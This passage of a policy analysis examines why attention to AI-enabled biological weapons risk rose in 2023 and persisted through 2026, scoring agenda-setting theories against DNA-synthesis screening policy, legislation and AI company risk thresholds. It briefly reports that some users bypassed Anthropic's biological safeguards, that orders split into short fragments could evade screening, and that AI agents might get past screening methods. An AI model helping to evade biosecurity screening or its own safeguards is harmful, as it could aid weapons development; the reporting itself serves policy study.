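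Arenas also influence one another, so attention to a problem can grow through the positive feedback that Baumgartner and Jones described. To hold that attention, the problem needs sustained drama, but a warning becomes less dramatic each time it is repeated. Something like this happened with climate change, which became a major public subject in the United States during the heat and drought of 1988 and then lost some of its prominence even though the planet kept warming.

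A problem that loses the top position can still get some attention. *Celebrity status* quotes Geels and Penna's (2015) summary of Hilgartner and Bosk's hierarchy, in which a few problems have celebrity status, a larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups keep them alive, and most remain on the margins. AI-bio risk probably never had celebrity status among the general public, but for a few months in 2023 it came close among the senior officials writing the American order and preparing the Bletchley summit. The biosecurity organisations made it likely that the subject would settle in the middle group, where screening had already been for many years.

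On this account, AI-bio risk in late 2023 was most likely to lose attention to a stronger competing issue. Some of the possible competitors came from AI policy itself, including faked videos in an election year, lost jobs and competition with China over chips. These could push biology down the agenda even while attention to AI as a whole was rising, and a count of AI bills or AI news stories would not show the decline.

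The idea's weakness is that nobody knows an arena's capacity in advance. An analyst who sees attention to one problem fall can nearly always find another problem that was then gaining it and call that the cause. The explanation is convincing only if the two problems competed for the same hearing days, staff or pages. Governments can also add capacity by hiring people to work on a subject permanently, which reduces the competition.

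### What a burst leaves behind

Baumgartner and Jones argued that a burst of public attention leaves changes that remain after the attention fades. During the burst, governments create agencies, write rules and set budgets. These determine who takes part in later decisions and what those people regard as the usual policy. The joint committee on nuclear power, for example, lasted about three decades.

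Downs wrote much the same about his final stage, although this is often presented as a rebuttal of him. The difference is in emphasis. Downs thought the surviving programmes would often have some effect, while Baumgartner and Jones see them as the main result of the episode. A fall in attention is therefore not necessarily bad news for the people who wanted action, since an agency with a settled budget and no reporters covering it may get more done.

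Baumgartner and Jones also distinguished bursts of enthusiasm from bursts of criticism. Enthusiasm tends to produce new institutions run by people who favour the activity, while criticism tends to break up existing ones. The burst of 2023 was an unusual mixture of the two. Politicians feared what AI might do, but they gave the work on DNA to agencies and specialists already doing it. The theory would therefore predict that the burst would leave the existing screening community stronger.

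By the end of 2023, attention to the issue had already left some legacy. Britain had set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and the United States had announced one inside NIST. The deadlines and yearly reports in Biden's order would also bring officials back to the subject at regular intervals.

How long such things last depends a lot on their legal form, and most of the American legacy depended on an executive order that a new president could revoke. In 1972 Downs cited the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the federal campaign against poverty, as an institution that had outlasted public interest, but Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981. Head Start, the preschool programme that the office had launched, had moved to another department and still exists. The survival of an office is therefore a poor measure of its legacy.

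A surviving agency does not keep its subject prominent either. The magazine Resources reported a January 1996 poll in which Americans ranked the environment fourteenth out of fifteen national problems, 25 years after the Environmental Protection Agency was created. The magazine added that people could make even a "settled" issue like this nationally prominent again if they lost confidence in how their leaders were handling it.

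### A mathematical curve for forgetting

Researchers who study collective memory have an equation for how attention declines, which the political theories lack. Candia and Uzzi (2020), in *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity*, describe a model that Candia had published with other colleagues the year before. The model divides the attention that a song, patent or scientific paper receives into communicative memory, which comes from people talking about it, and cultural memory, which comes from records, as when a researcher finds an old paper in a database. Communicative memory fades quickly and cultural memory fades slowly, so total attention drops steeply at first and then levels off.

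If *t* is the time since the start, total attention *S* is the sum of communicative memory *u* and cultural memory *v*:

*S*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) + *v*(*t*)

*u*(*t*) = *N* e^(−(*p* + *r*)*t*)

*v*(*t*) = *N* × *r* / (*p* + *r* − *q*) × [e^(−*qt*) − e^(−(*p* + *r*)*t*)]

*N* is the attention at the start, all of it from talk. Talk is lost for good at rate *p* and passes into records at rate *r*, and records lose attention at rate *q*.

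As an invented example, suppose a subject starts with 100 units of attention and the yearly rates are *p* = 0.75, *r* = 0.10 and *q* = 0.05. About 49 units remain after one year, 27 after two, 11 after five and nearly 8 after ten. Records overtake talk as the main source of attention after about two years and nine months. If talk passed into records at three times the rate (*r* = 0.30), about 24 units would remain after five years instead of 11. In policy, the equivalent of a record might be a rule, an official report or an office, so the model illustrates in simple form why institutions matter more for lasting attention than the size of the original burst.

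The curve doesn't give a date for the end of concern about AI-bio risk, because the rates vary enormously with the subject. When researchers fitted it to yearly data, records took over after roughly 5 to 10 years for songs and films, and after 15 to 30 years for athletes' biographies. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) applied a related model, with a different formula for the fast phase, to mentions of people who had recently died, and found that the switch took 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) cautions that the yearly model would not apply to day-to-day changes. Nobody seems to have estimated the rates for a policy issue, and the handful of federal actions on screening each year is far too small a sample for it.

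There are also reasons to doubt that policy follows this shape at all. Unlike a song, which stays the same after its release, AI-bio risk can change with each new AI system. Officials have to return to a subject when a deadline or a budget comes round, whereas people can choose whether to play a song. The model also describes an average over many comparable items, after researchers adjust for popular things attracting more attention, and it isn't obvious which items would be comparable to AI-bio risk.

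The most serious difficulty is that the equation doesn't allow forgotten ideas to regain attention. Candia and Uzzi treat oblivion as a final state, although they also compare old knowledge to books in a library basement that a community can retrieve if it wants them. The White House revived the advisory board's 2006 recommendation after it had fallen out of attention.

### Predictions from late 2023

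The table states what each theory would have led someone to expect at the end of 2023. It includes the theory of policy entrepreneurs, which doesn't address duration separately but implies that attention lasts as long as capable people keep working to sustain it. The last column matters most, because a theory predicts nothing if no observation could count against it.

| Theory | Expected duration | Cause of decline | What remains | What would count against it |
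|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdon's policy windows | Brief, with no number | A decision satisfies people, effort fails, the event fades or key people leave | Proposals that wait for the next window | Major new decisions continue steadily through a quiet period and a change of president |
| Downs's issue-attention cycle | A short time, with no number | The public notices the cost, gets bored or turns to a newer issue | Programmes, and more attention than before the cycle began | Public interest stays high for years without any dramatic event, or falls back to its earlier level |
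| Hilgartner and Bosk's carrying capacity | Until a stronger rival appears, with no number | Another problem takes the available room | A smaller place on the agenda, which professionals keep open | Attention collapses although no rival has gained room in the same arena |
| Baumgartner and Jones's punctuated equilibrium | No number for attention, but years or decades for its results | Leaders turn to other subjects | Agencies, rules and budgets | Governments drop the new rules and offices without replacing them once attention falls |
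| Policy entrepreneurs | As long as advocates keep investing, with no number | Advocates give up, lose funding or change subject | Networks, drafts and expertise | Attention continues after the main advocates leave, or collapses while their effort is unchanged |
| Candia and Uzzi's decay curve | A number only if someone estimates the rates, which nobody has done for policy | People stop talking, and records slowly lose readers | A low level of attention that comes from records | Attention holds steady from the start, or falls and then climbs back to its old peak |

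## What happened to the issue from 2024 to 2026

Under Kingdon's account, two elections were dates to watch, and the governing party lost both. Rishi Sunak left office in July 2024 and Joe Biden in January 2025. The Trump administration took up DNA screening within four months of taking office, which suggests that concern about AI-bio risk had not depended mainly on those two leaders. The administration then took another year and a half to produce a rule.

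### From Biden's framework to a missed deadline

The first year after Biden's order went largely to plan. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande, 2026) describes the two stages of OSTP's April 2024 framework. From 26 April 2025, suppliers to federally funded researchers would compare sequences of 200 letters or more with lists of regulated pathogens and toxins. From 13 October 2026, they would check stretches of 50 letters, look for sequences known to contribute to disease even if they came from an unlisted organism, and watch for short pieces that a customer could join into something dangerous.

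Policymakers also continued to address biological risks from AI in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May, governments listed help with chemical or biological weapons among the AI capabilities that could pose severe risks. In August, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against the same danger, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

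Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This ended the requirement for AI developers to report large training runs and test results to the government, and removed the lower reporting threshold for biological models. The Congressional Research Service's November 2026 briefing mentions no federal replacement for these duties. The screening framework was a separate document, so the revocation did not formally end it.

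Executive Order 14292 followed on 5 May 2025, nine days after the framework's first stage was due to begin. It mainly concerned dangerous laboratory research, but it also told OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Cerles and colleagues note that the order aimed to extend screening to research without federal money, which they say is about a quarter of American work on human pathogens. In February 2026, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* credited Trump with speeding up the move towards binding rules, because the order called for ways to enforce them.

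By then OSTP was six months past its deadline of 3 August 2025. Nobody had withdrawn the old framework, but everybody expected it to change. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, put a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* saying that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Cerles and colleagues, writing in early 2026, described uncertainty over whether and how agencies would enforce it. The stricter second stage was still scheduled, and on 2 October 2026 Ram complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers had eleven days left and still lacked the promised guidance.

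Officials may have missed the deadline because the work was hard, as other evidence from the period suggests they had not lost interest. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for required screening. That September, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI to verify compliance.

The other half of Executive Order 14292 produced a result first, a policy dated 20 July 2026 that ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways with serious consequences for society. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the policy replaced rules based on lists of pathogens with a judgement of risk that can apply to any biological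 agent.

AI has a small part in that policy. The policy covers an agent first designed on a computer once a researcher plans to make it. The ban excludes purely computational work, including building the design software, unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of such research, as saying that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

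### The screening policy of 5 November 2026

OSTP's replacement for the framework finally appeared exactly 18 months after Trump's order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes its main requirements:

- **Buyers.** Anyone with federal life-sciences money, including subcontractors, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers.
- **Suppliers.** A certified supplier must run every order of 50 letters or more through screening software that NIST has verified. It must also check customers, report orders it can't clear and keep records for at least eight years.
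- **Machines.** A benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- **Standards.** NIST will decide which sequences count as dangerous, and will test both screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them.
- **Penalties.** Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university.

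The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years after the federal advisory board first recommended a funding condition.

The policy's funding condition doesn't apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. The policy encourages suppliers to screen every order, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that nothing enforces this. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, which Cerles and colleagues estimate at about $15 an order. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy's duties fall on suppliers and their customers, so three years after governments became alarmed about AI, the policy hardly applies to AI companies.

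The journal *Science* asked three specialists who have worked on the subject for years for their reactions, and all three gave guarded approval. 王 (2026) summarised their reactions for Chinese readers in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US introduces new rules regulating synthetic DNA").

Drew Endy, now at Stanford, considered the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. The 2024 framework had already made screening a funding condition on paper, but it largely let suppliers vouch for themselves, so the addition of verification matters more than the end of voluntary screening. Endy also worried that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding.

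Kevin Esvelt was glad the government had started to act and thought misuse would become harder. But he found some important wording vague and noted that an attacker could order pieces shorter than 50 letters from several suppliers and join them. He hoped suppliers would respond by screening all their customers, since a skilled person working alone might have no federal grant.

Gronvall had broader objections. The policy applies only in the United States, it covers new synthesisers but not the many already in laboratories, and people can alter a pathogen's DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She thought screening was necessary but wanted more spent on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help in any pandemic.

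Specialists disagree about how serious Esvelt's point about short pieces is. The eight whom Cerles and colleagues consulted thought that building long sequences from 30-letter pieces was extremely difficult, and they settled on 50 letters as a practical threshold. Monrad and colleagues were more concerned. The day after the policy came out, they wrote that new ways of assembling genomes from short pieces had appeared in the previous six months, and that AI agents might get past many existing screening methods unless developers patched them. Sentinel Bio is now funding work on shorter sequences and on other physical chokepoints, such as contract laboratories. Its staff still welcomed the policy as a big step, so the concern about short pieces looks like a real technical worry rather than a reason to oppose the rule.

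### What Congress passed, and what will lapse

A later president could undo the November policy, so supporters of screening also want a statute. The table shows the main measures before the 119th Congress, which sits from January 2025 to 3 January 2027.

| Measure | Introduced | What it does or would do | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOSECURE Act | Earlier Congresses | Restricts federal purchases from biotechnology companies of concern | Law since 18 December 2025 |
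| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029) | 2025 | Has NIST research and help develop screening standards | Passed the House in July 2026 |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) | 29 January 2026 | Has the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen | Not passed |
| H.R. 10197 | 31 August 2026 | Sets security rules for DNA synthesis in commerce | Not passed |
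| Two bills on biotechnology as critical infrastructure | September 2026 | Bring biotechnology sites and genetic data under federal protection | Not passed |

S. 3741 is the broadest of the screening bills. Besides the mandate, it would set up a testing ground for biosecurity tools at NIST and have the executive branch review its scattered biosecurity powers and start filling the gaps, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Its House counterpart has its own text, and Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Nuclear Threat Initiative sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them.

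Only H.R. 3029 has passed a chamber of Congress. Its supporters brought it up on 20 July 2026 under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, 2026). It is the least demanding of the three screening bills, since it would produce better standards without requiring anyone to follow them. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that later stages of lawmaking are harder to get through, and it suggests that a mandate is still difficult to pass.

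All the unpassed bills lapse on 3 January 2027, including H.R. 3029, even though it has passed the House. A screening mandate could still pass at the last minute as part of an annual defence bill, as the BIOSECURE Act did. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative is aiming for a law early in the next Congress, so its staff don't seem to be counting on one in this Congress.

Outside support grew during 2026. The open letter of 3 June, published as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), called for a legal duty to screen orders and keep records. Its signatories included life scientists, former White House officials and the AI company heads already mentioned. The Congressional Research Service notes that the letter also called for screening orders for synthesis equipment, and that some members of the suppliers' consortium signed it. The suppliers' signatures are more significant than those of the AI company heads,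 because suppliers would have to carry out the screening, while a mandate on DNA suppliers would cost an AI company almost nothing.

OpenAI's endorsements in September are harder to interpret. *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, lists the Scale Biology Act, the Web of Biological Data Act and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act. OpenAI said they would help stop AI from accelerating biological threats. The report doesn't list either of the two bills that would require screening. The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act seems to have much the same purpose as S. 4069, which would direct NIST to make biological datasets "ready for use" in AI models. That sounds more like help for research than a safeguard. But in the same announcement, OpenAI accepted a burden by backing a provision of the Frontier Act that would put independent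 evaluators inside leading AI companies.

The states went further on AI itself, and at least two frontier AI laws name biological weapons. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, includes in its definition of catastrophic risk a model's expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, covers the same types of weapons and takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither regulates the sale of DNA.

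### Rivalry with China

In 2025 the debate over AI in Washington shifted from safety to competition. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January, and in February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In July the White House published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

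Biological risk stayed on the agenda, although this could easily have pushed it off. The same plan included the section on screening, and NTI cites it for the view that voluntary measures are not enough. Competition with China gave advocates another reason to want rules, and gave Republicans a reason unconnected to Biden. When Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, he said that American biotechnology was too important to fall into the wrong hands or be "hamstrung by outdated federal policies". Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026) discusses his bill alongside a letter that the House committee on China sent to the FBI and the intelligence agencies about GenScript, a large DNA supplier with Chinese ties.

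Supporters of biosecurity legislation also made economic arguments. When the House passed H.R. 3029, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* discussed security and competitiveness together. In *Rep. Andrea Salinas Celebrates the Passage of Two Bipartisan Bills* (2026), a statement from Salinas's office, the bill's sponsor stressed its value to industry in Oregon. Both statements gave little sign that fear of chatbots had once brought the issue to the White House.

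In the process, the issue lost some focus. Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security*, a legal survey from August 2026, groups Washington's concerns about Chinese biotechnology under supply chains, competition and biosecurity. Under biosecurity, it discusses Chinese access to Americans' genetic data and an illegal laboratory in California, which have little to do with an untrained person asking a chatbot for help making a bioweapon.

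The BIOSECURE Act, a law on biology and national security that Congress passed in 2025, similarly dealt with China rather than AI-assisted attack. K&L Gates' *BIOSECURE Act* (2026) traces it to fears that foreign adversaries use biotechnology firms to collect sensitive biological data or control supply chains. Concern about China may not have competed directly with concern about AI-assisted attack, since no screening mandate was close to a vote in 2025.

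### Did cyber risk displace biology?

In 2026, AI hacking became a stronger rival for attention. In April, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI described the attack in a technical report the following month. In September, *Path to Astra* placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of OpenAI's risk scale.

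Cyber risk now had a real incident with a victim, which biological risk had never had. The incident meets Birkland's conditions for a focusing event better than any of the biological demonstrations of 2023. On Hilgartner and Bosk's account, biological risk should have lost attention to cyber risk.

There is little sign of that in the federal record on screening. Mehta and Hopkins counted seven actions in 2024, three in 2025 and one by March 2026. H.R. 10197 and the November policy bring the 2026 total to three, or four if one includes the letters of 9 September in which two House chairmen asked research agencies about threats from DNA synthesis and AI (The National Law Review, *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security*, 2026). The drop came between 2024 and 2025, before Mythos, and activity has been roughly level since.

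The opposite theory, that alarm about cyber risk revived concern about biology, fits the dates of only some of these events. The open letter, H.R. 10197 and OpenAI's endorsements all came after April 2026, and Reuters linked the endorsements to rising concern about advanced AI in general. But S. 3741 came before Mythos, Trump had ordered the November policy a year and a half earlier, and the letter continued a campaign that was well under way. Alarm about cyber risk may have made AI companies more willing to support regulation of any kind, but it can't have started most of this activity.

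A more convincing explanation for why biological risk has stayed on the agenda is that it is now grouped with cyber risk. Anthropic's policy proposal of June 2026 lists biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and automated research as the risks for governments to address. OpenAI's governance framework of May has a similar list. When a hacking incident prompts legislators to seek a law on frontier AI, the draft they start from will probably already cover biological weapons, as the two state laws do. Hilgartner and Bosk described problems as competing for space, but problems covered by the same document can gain attention together.

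Mixing problems can also change what each one means. Two bills announced on 24 September 2026 would have the federal cybersecurity agency protect biotechnology sites and genetic data (The National Law Review, *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*). The bills apply a cyber response to a biological subject, protecting against theft and sabotage rather than pathogens.

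Competition is more likely where both subjects need the same staff. NIST must write the screening standards and test the screeners, and it also houses the centre that evaluates AI models for security risks. The November policy makes NIST's screening duties "subject to the availability of funding". If the centre's work on cyber risk grows while NIST's budget doesn't, screening could suffer even if no politician decides it matters less.

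Press attention is harder to judge. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, a reading list from November 2026, has eight headlines on biological and related threats, five of which mention AI or language models. They come from publications as different as *Nature* and *The Telegraph*. The subject clearly still interests editors, but specialists compiled the list, so it can't show whether general news outlets have turned to other subjects.

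### Test results in place of an attack

Before 2023, officials had no regular figures on AI-bio risk. They now have them in a limited sense, because the leading companies test each major new model for dangerous biological knowledge and compare the results with their own thresholds.

Anthropic and OpenAI both raised their level of concern in 2025. On 22 May Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. On 17 July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, its level for models that might meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. Both companies described the step as a precaution, and OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI didn't use "High" for cyber risk until February 2026.

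Anthropic went further in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, judging that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the company's next threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons. In September, according to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic disclosed that some users had bypassed its biological safeguards. They were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant harm.

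Such announcements partly serve as indicators in Kingdon's sense. They recur without anyone staging a demonstration, and each one gives reporters and officials a reason to return to the subject even though no attack has happened. DeLeo and colleagues' idea that accumulating signs can act like an event applies better now than it did in 2023, because there is now a series of announcements to follow.

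AI companies' test results are weaker indicators than disease counts or unemployment figures because the companies choose the tests, set the thresholds and sometimes revise both. Crossing a threshold also makes news mainly the first time. OpenAI classified its next several models as "High" in biology too, but officials learned little new from those classifications.

A threshold also doesn't measure what people can do in a laboratory. In a 2025 trial, novices tried laboratory tasks with and without AI. Homeland Security News Wire lists an analysis of the trial by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Its title asks why the models had not helped the novices, and part of the answer was that the models often gave wrong advice. The trial used models older than those of 2026, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's later judgement about well-resourced groups. But officials who followed only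 the companies' thresholds would have missed the trial.

There is little evidence that threshold announcements influenced governments. Anthropic's announcement came 17 days after Trump signed Executive Order 14292, so it can't have caused the order. OpenAI's came six days before the AI Action Plan, when the plan was presumably almost finished. The system card for Mythos 5 appeared six days after the open letter. Companies may have shared results privately beforehand, as Anthropic did in 2023. However, the public dates suggest that the tests more likely sustained attention than triggered any of the main federal decisions.

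### Scoring the predictions

The verdicts below apply the tests from late 2023 to this record. They count what officials did, unless the prediction was about the public.

| Prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon: the window would be brief | Undecided | The AI order lasted under 15 months, but major decisions on screening continued under a new president |
| Kingdon: unused proposals would wait for another opening | Borne out | Trump's order took up screening again, and S. 3741 took up the old call to cover every buyer |
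| Downs: public interest would fade | Undecided | No survey series follows public concern about AI and biology |
| Downs: effort would stay above its earlier level | Borne out | Three federal actions on screening in 2025 and at least three in 2026, against three in all from 2006 to 2018 |
| An inference from Downs: interest in controlling AI models would fade before interest in screening | Undecided | True of federal rules in 2025, but states passed laws on AI models while Congress passed none requiring screening |
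| Peters and Hogwood: officials would soon rewrite the new rules | Borne out | The 2026 policy replaced the 2024 framework and is stricter |
| Hilgartner and Bosk: a stronger rival would push biology down | Contradicted so far | Official activity held steady in 2026 as cyber risk rose |
| Hilgartner and Bosk: professionals would keep a smaller place open | Borne out | The same organisations kept supplying drafts, testimony and software |
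| Baumgartner and Jones: rules and offices would outlast the burst | Borne out, with one exception | The funding condition and both governments' AI testing institutes survive, but the reporting duties for AI developers do not |
| Policy entrepreneurs: attention would last while advocates kept investing | Undecided | The main organisations never reduced their effort, so the record contains no test |
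| Candia and Uzzi: a steep fall, then a long tail | Undecided | Counts of seven, three and three look right, but three numbers will fit many curves |

The conclusion about Kingdon's window is the most open to dispute. Two presidents made three major decisions on DNA screening, in April 2024, May 2025 and November 2026, and that steady activity counts against a simple version of his theory. A defender could answer that there were two windows, and that screening happened to suit both. On this account, Biden's opened because of AI, and Trump's because of anger about risky virus research and the suspected laboratory origin of COVID-19. That is a fair reading of the orders, but it saves Kingdon's prediction by deciding after the events how many windows there were.

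Even where the figures fit Downs's prediction, the causes he proposed fit poorly. He expected attention to fall when people saw what a remedy would cost or got bored. The largest single loss, the end of the reporting duties, came from a new president who thought Biden's order burdened American AI companies. Cost was part of that argument, but the public had not gone through a period of discovering it. People also remained wary of AI as a whole. Pew found that 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, compared with 52 per cent in August 2023.

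The contradiction of Hilgartner and Bosk is provisional because much of the official activity in 2026 carried out instructions from 2025, and ongoing work is the last thing a new rival issue would displace. Any displacement should appear in what officials start from now on.

Baumgartner and Jones's account fits these events best, partly because of the missed deadline. Once Trump had signed an order with a date in it, someone in the White House had to produce a policy, and that obligation lasted through fifteen months of delay. The order did not keep the subject prominent, and for long stretches hardly anyone outside the field can have noticed it, but it ensured that someone was still responsible for the work in November 2026. The reporting duties for AI developers had no such protection after January 2025, and they are the part of Biden's biological programme that disappeared.

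Two events in 2027 will help settle the undecided verdicts. The next Congress opens in January with no screening bill pending, so sponsors will have to decide whether the subject is still worth their time. The funding condition takes full effect in October, if NIST has had the money to verify any screeners by then.

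## Whether the theories explain the rise or only describe it

All three theories can account for the rise of concern about AI-bio risk, but they could probably have accounted for almost any other outcome too, which would mean they don't explain why this one happened. Behind nearly every new policy, somebody saw a problem, somebody had a proposal and politicians were willing to act, so an analyst can almost always report that three streams met. An abrupt change counts as a punctuation, and a gradual one counts as one of the small adjustments that Baumgartner and Jones expect the rest of the time. Somebody will also have worked hard for the change, and the analyst can call that person the policy entrepreneur.

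Kingdon's theory does allow for failure. Cairney and Zahariadis note that attention may shift to another problem before anyone has solved the first. But researchers usually notice a policy window because policy changed while it was open, and nobody keeps a list of the windows that closed without a change.

### Two reviews of the research

Michael Jones (not the Bryan Jones of punctuated equilibrium) led the larger review, *A River Runs Through It* (2016). His team found 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited Kingdon's theory, but only 311 applied it. Of these, 88 per cent were qualitative, about a third discussed all five main concepts (the three streams, the window and the entrepreneur), and 39 (one in eight) stated clear hypotheses. The team also found that researchers often used the same terms to mean different things.

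Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, reviewed a sample more favorable to the theory. They read 41 articles, mostly from a list that one of its leading supporters had compiled to illustrate good work, and only three tested hypotheses. Michael Jones worked on both reviews, so they aren't independent, but it is hard to attribute this low figure to critics picking weak articles.

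They attribute this to a low "barrier to entry". A researcher can read one book, or a couple of its chapters, and write a publishable case study without a codebook or a hypothesis. The concepts are also easy to adapt. The largest group in the sample, 15 articles, revised them to suit a different country or level of government. A study of China found that technically infeasible proposals could help bring about change, although Kingdon thought specialists tended to drop them. Cairney and Jones say this almost contradicts a key part of the theory, but they treat it as a limit on where the theory applies.

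One of the few real tests, in Canada, found that policy windows after routine events such as elections were far more common than random ones. The window that opened in 2023 was unusual by that standard, since it came between elections and followed a product launch.

Other theories have a similar problem. Cairney and Jones cite a review of 80 studies that used a rival theory, the advocacy coalition framework, and 55 per cent of those studies did not explicitly test any of the framework's hypotheses. Punctuated equilibrium has less of this problem because teams in several countries share a database and a codebook. These shared resources help researchers compare thousands of budget changes, but for a single episode like the one in 2023, "punctuation" still mostly describes the shape of the change.

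### Attempts to make the theory testable

Kingdon's supporters accepted much of this. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, list the development of hypotheses among the theory's main recent advances. The central hypothesis, from Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer in *Methods and Best Practices in Multiple Streams Applications*, is that an agenda change becomes more likely if a policy window opens, the streams are ready for coupling and an entrepreneur promotes the change.

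This is an improvement, because a researcher can look for each condition separately. But "more likely" means no single case can refute the hypothesis. If all three conditions were present in 2023 and governments acted, that counts slightly in its favour, but if governments had done nothing, a supporter could have blamed bad luck. A proper test needs many cases, including some in which a condition was missing.

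Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues (2021), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach in new political contexts*, moved in this direction with data from 20 countries. They used qualitative comparative analysis, recording whether each condition was present in each case and looking for the combinations that went with a given outcome. There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of technological risks.

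DeLeo and colleagues counted another 334 applications of the theory between 2014 and 2022, with the yearly number rising from 19 in 2014 to 59 in 2022. These counts show how popular the theory is, but not how rigorously people use it. In *Kingdon's multiple streams framework*, Cairney (2024) expects stricter methods to appeal to a small core of specialists but not to the many others who use the theory.

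The theories are more informative where they disagree. Kingdon thought a proposal needs years of softening up among specialists. Cairney and Jones point out that Baumgartner and Jones see less need for this, because a new venue may have no commitment to the existing policy. Biden's order supports both views, since it combined DNA screening with the much newer idea of compute reporting. Neither theory makes clear which measures need softening up.

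### The simpler explanation

Officials may have paid attention simply because AI systems improved and the evidence of danger grew. Most officials would probably give this explanation, which does not rely on policy streams or punctuations. It also makes clearer predictions about timing than the agenda-setting theories do.

| Account | When attention should rise | How the record compares |
|---|---|---|
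| Evidence-led | Soon after AI gains relevant abilities or tests show uplift, with a fall after reassuring results | It rose after GPT-4, but before the main controlled tests, and did not fall after they found no clear effect |
| Multiple streams | When a political opening coincides with a recognised problem and a ready proposal | The order fits, though activity on screening was already rising in 2022 |
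| Punctuated equilibrium | Late and then abruptly, as a new venue takes up the subject | The rise was abrupt and AI policy was a new venue, but the theory gives no date |
| Policy entrepreneurs | After sustained effort by people with access to officials | Years of advocacy came first, but advocates were also active in years when little happened |

The evidence-led account fits the events of 2023 well. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and biological weapons appeared in the White House commitments in July and in the executive order in October. The account also explains why federal AI strategies before 2021 barely covered biology, since the chatbots of that time could not have been much help in making a weapon.

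It accounts less well for responses to earlier advances. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold greatly improved predictions of protein shapes, but governments did not become noticeably more worried about AI and biological weapons. A defender can fairly reply that predicting protein shapes is some way from designing a pathogen or coaching a novice. The poliovirus experiment of 2002 is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Epstein and colleagues write that the experiment shifted the policy debate, although the result was not surprising. In that case policymakers responded more to a demonstration than to a new ability.

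The account can also become as hard to refute as the theories. Anthropic briefed officials privately in 2023, so someone can always credit a decision to evidence that the public never saw.

### What the uplift studies found, and when

Walsh uses a model that divides an attack into six steps: forming the intent, planning, obtaining biological data, making the pathogen, testing it and releasing it. The main studies of uplift cover only some of these steps.

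RAND tested whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. Teams of three played attackers for seven weeks, working up to 80 hours per person. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. In the final report of January 2024, experts' ratings of the plans showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. But RAND had published interim findings on 16 October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the order. It reported then that chatbots had not given explicit instructions for making a weapon but had offered guidance that could help someone plan an attack. The version officials could have read before the order was therefore more worrying than the final one.

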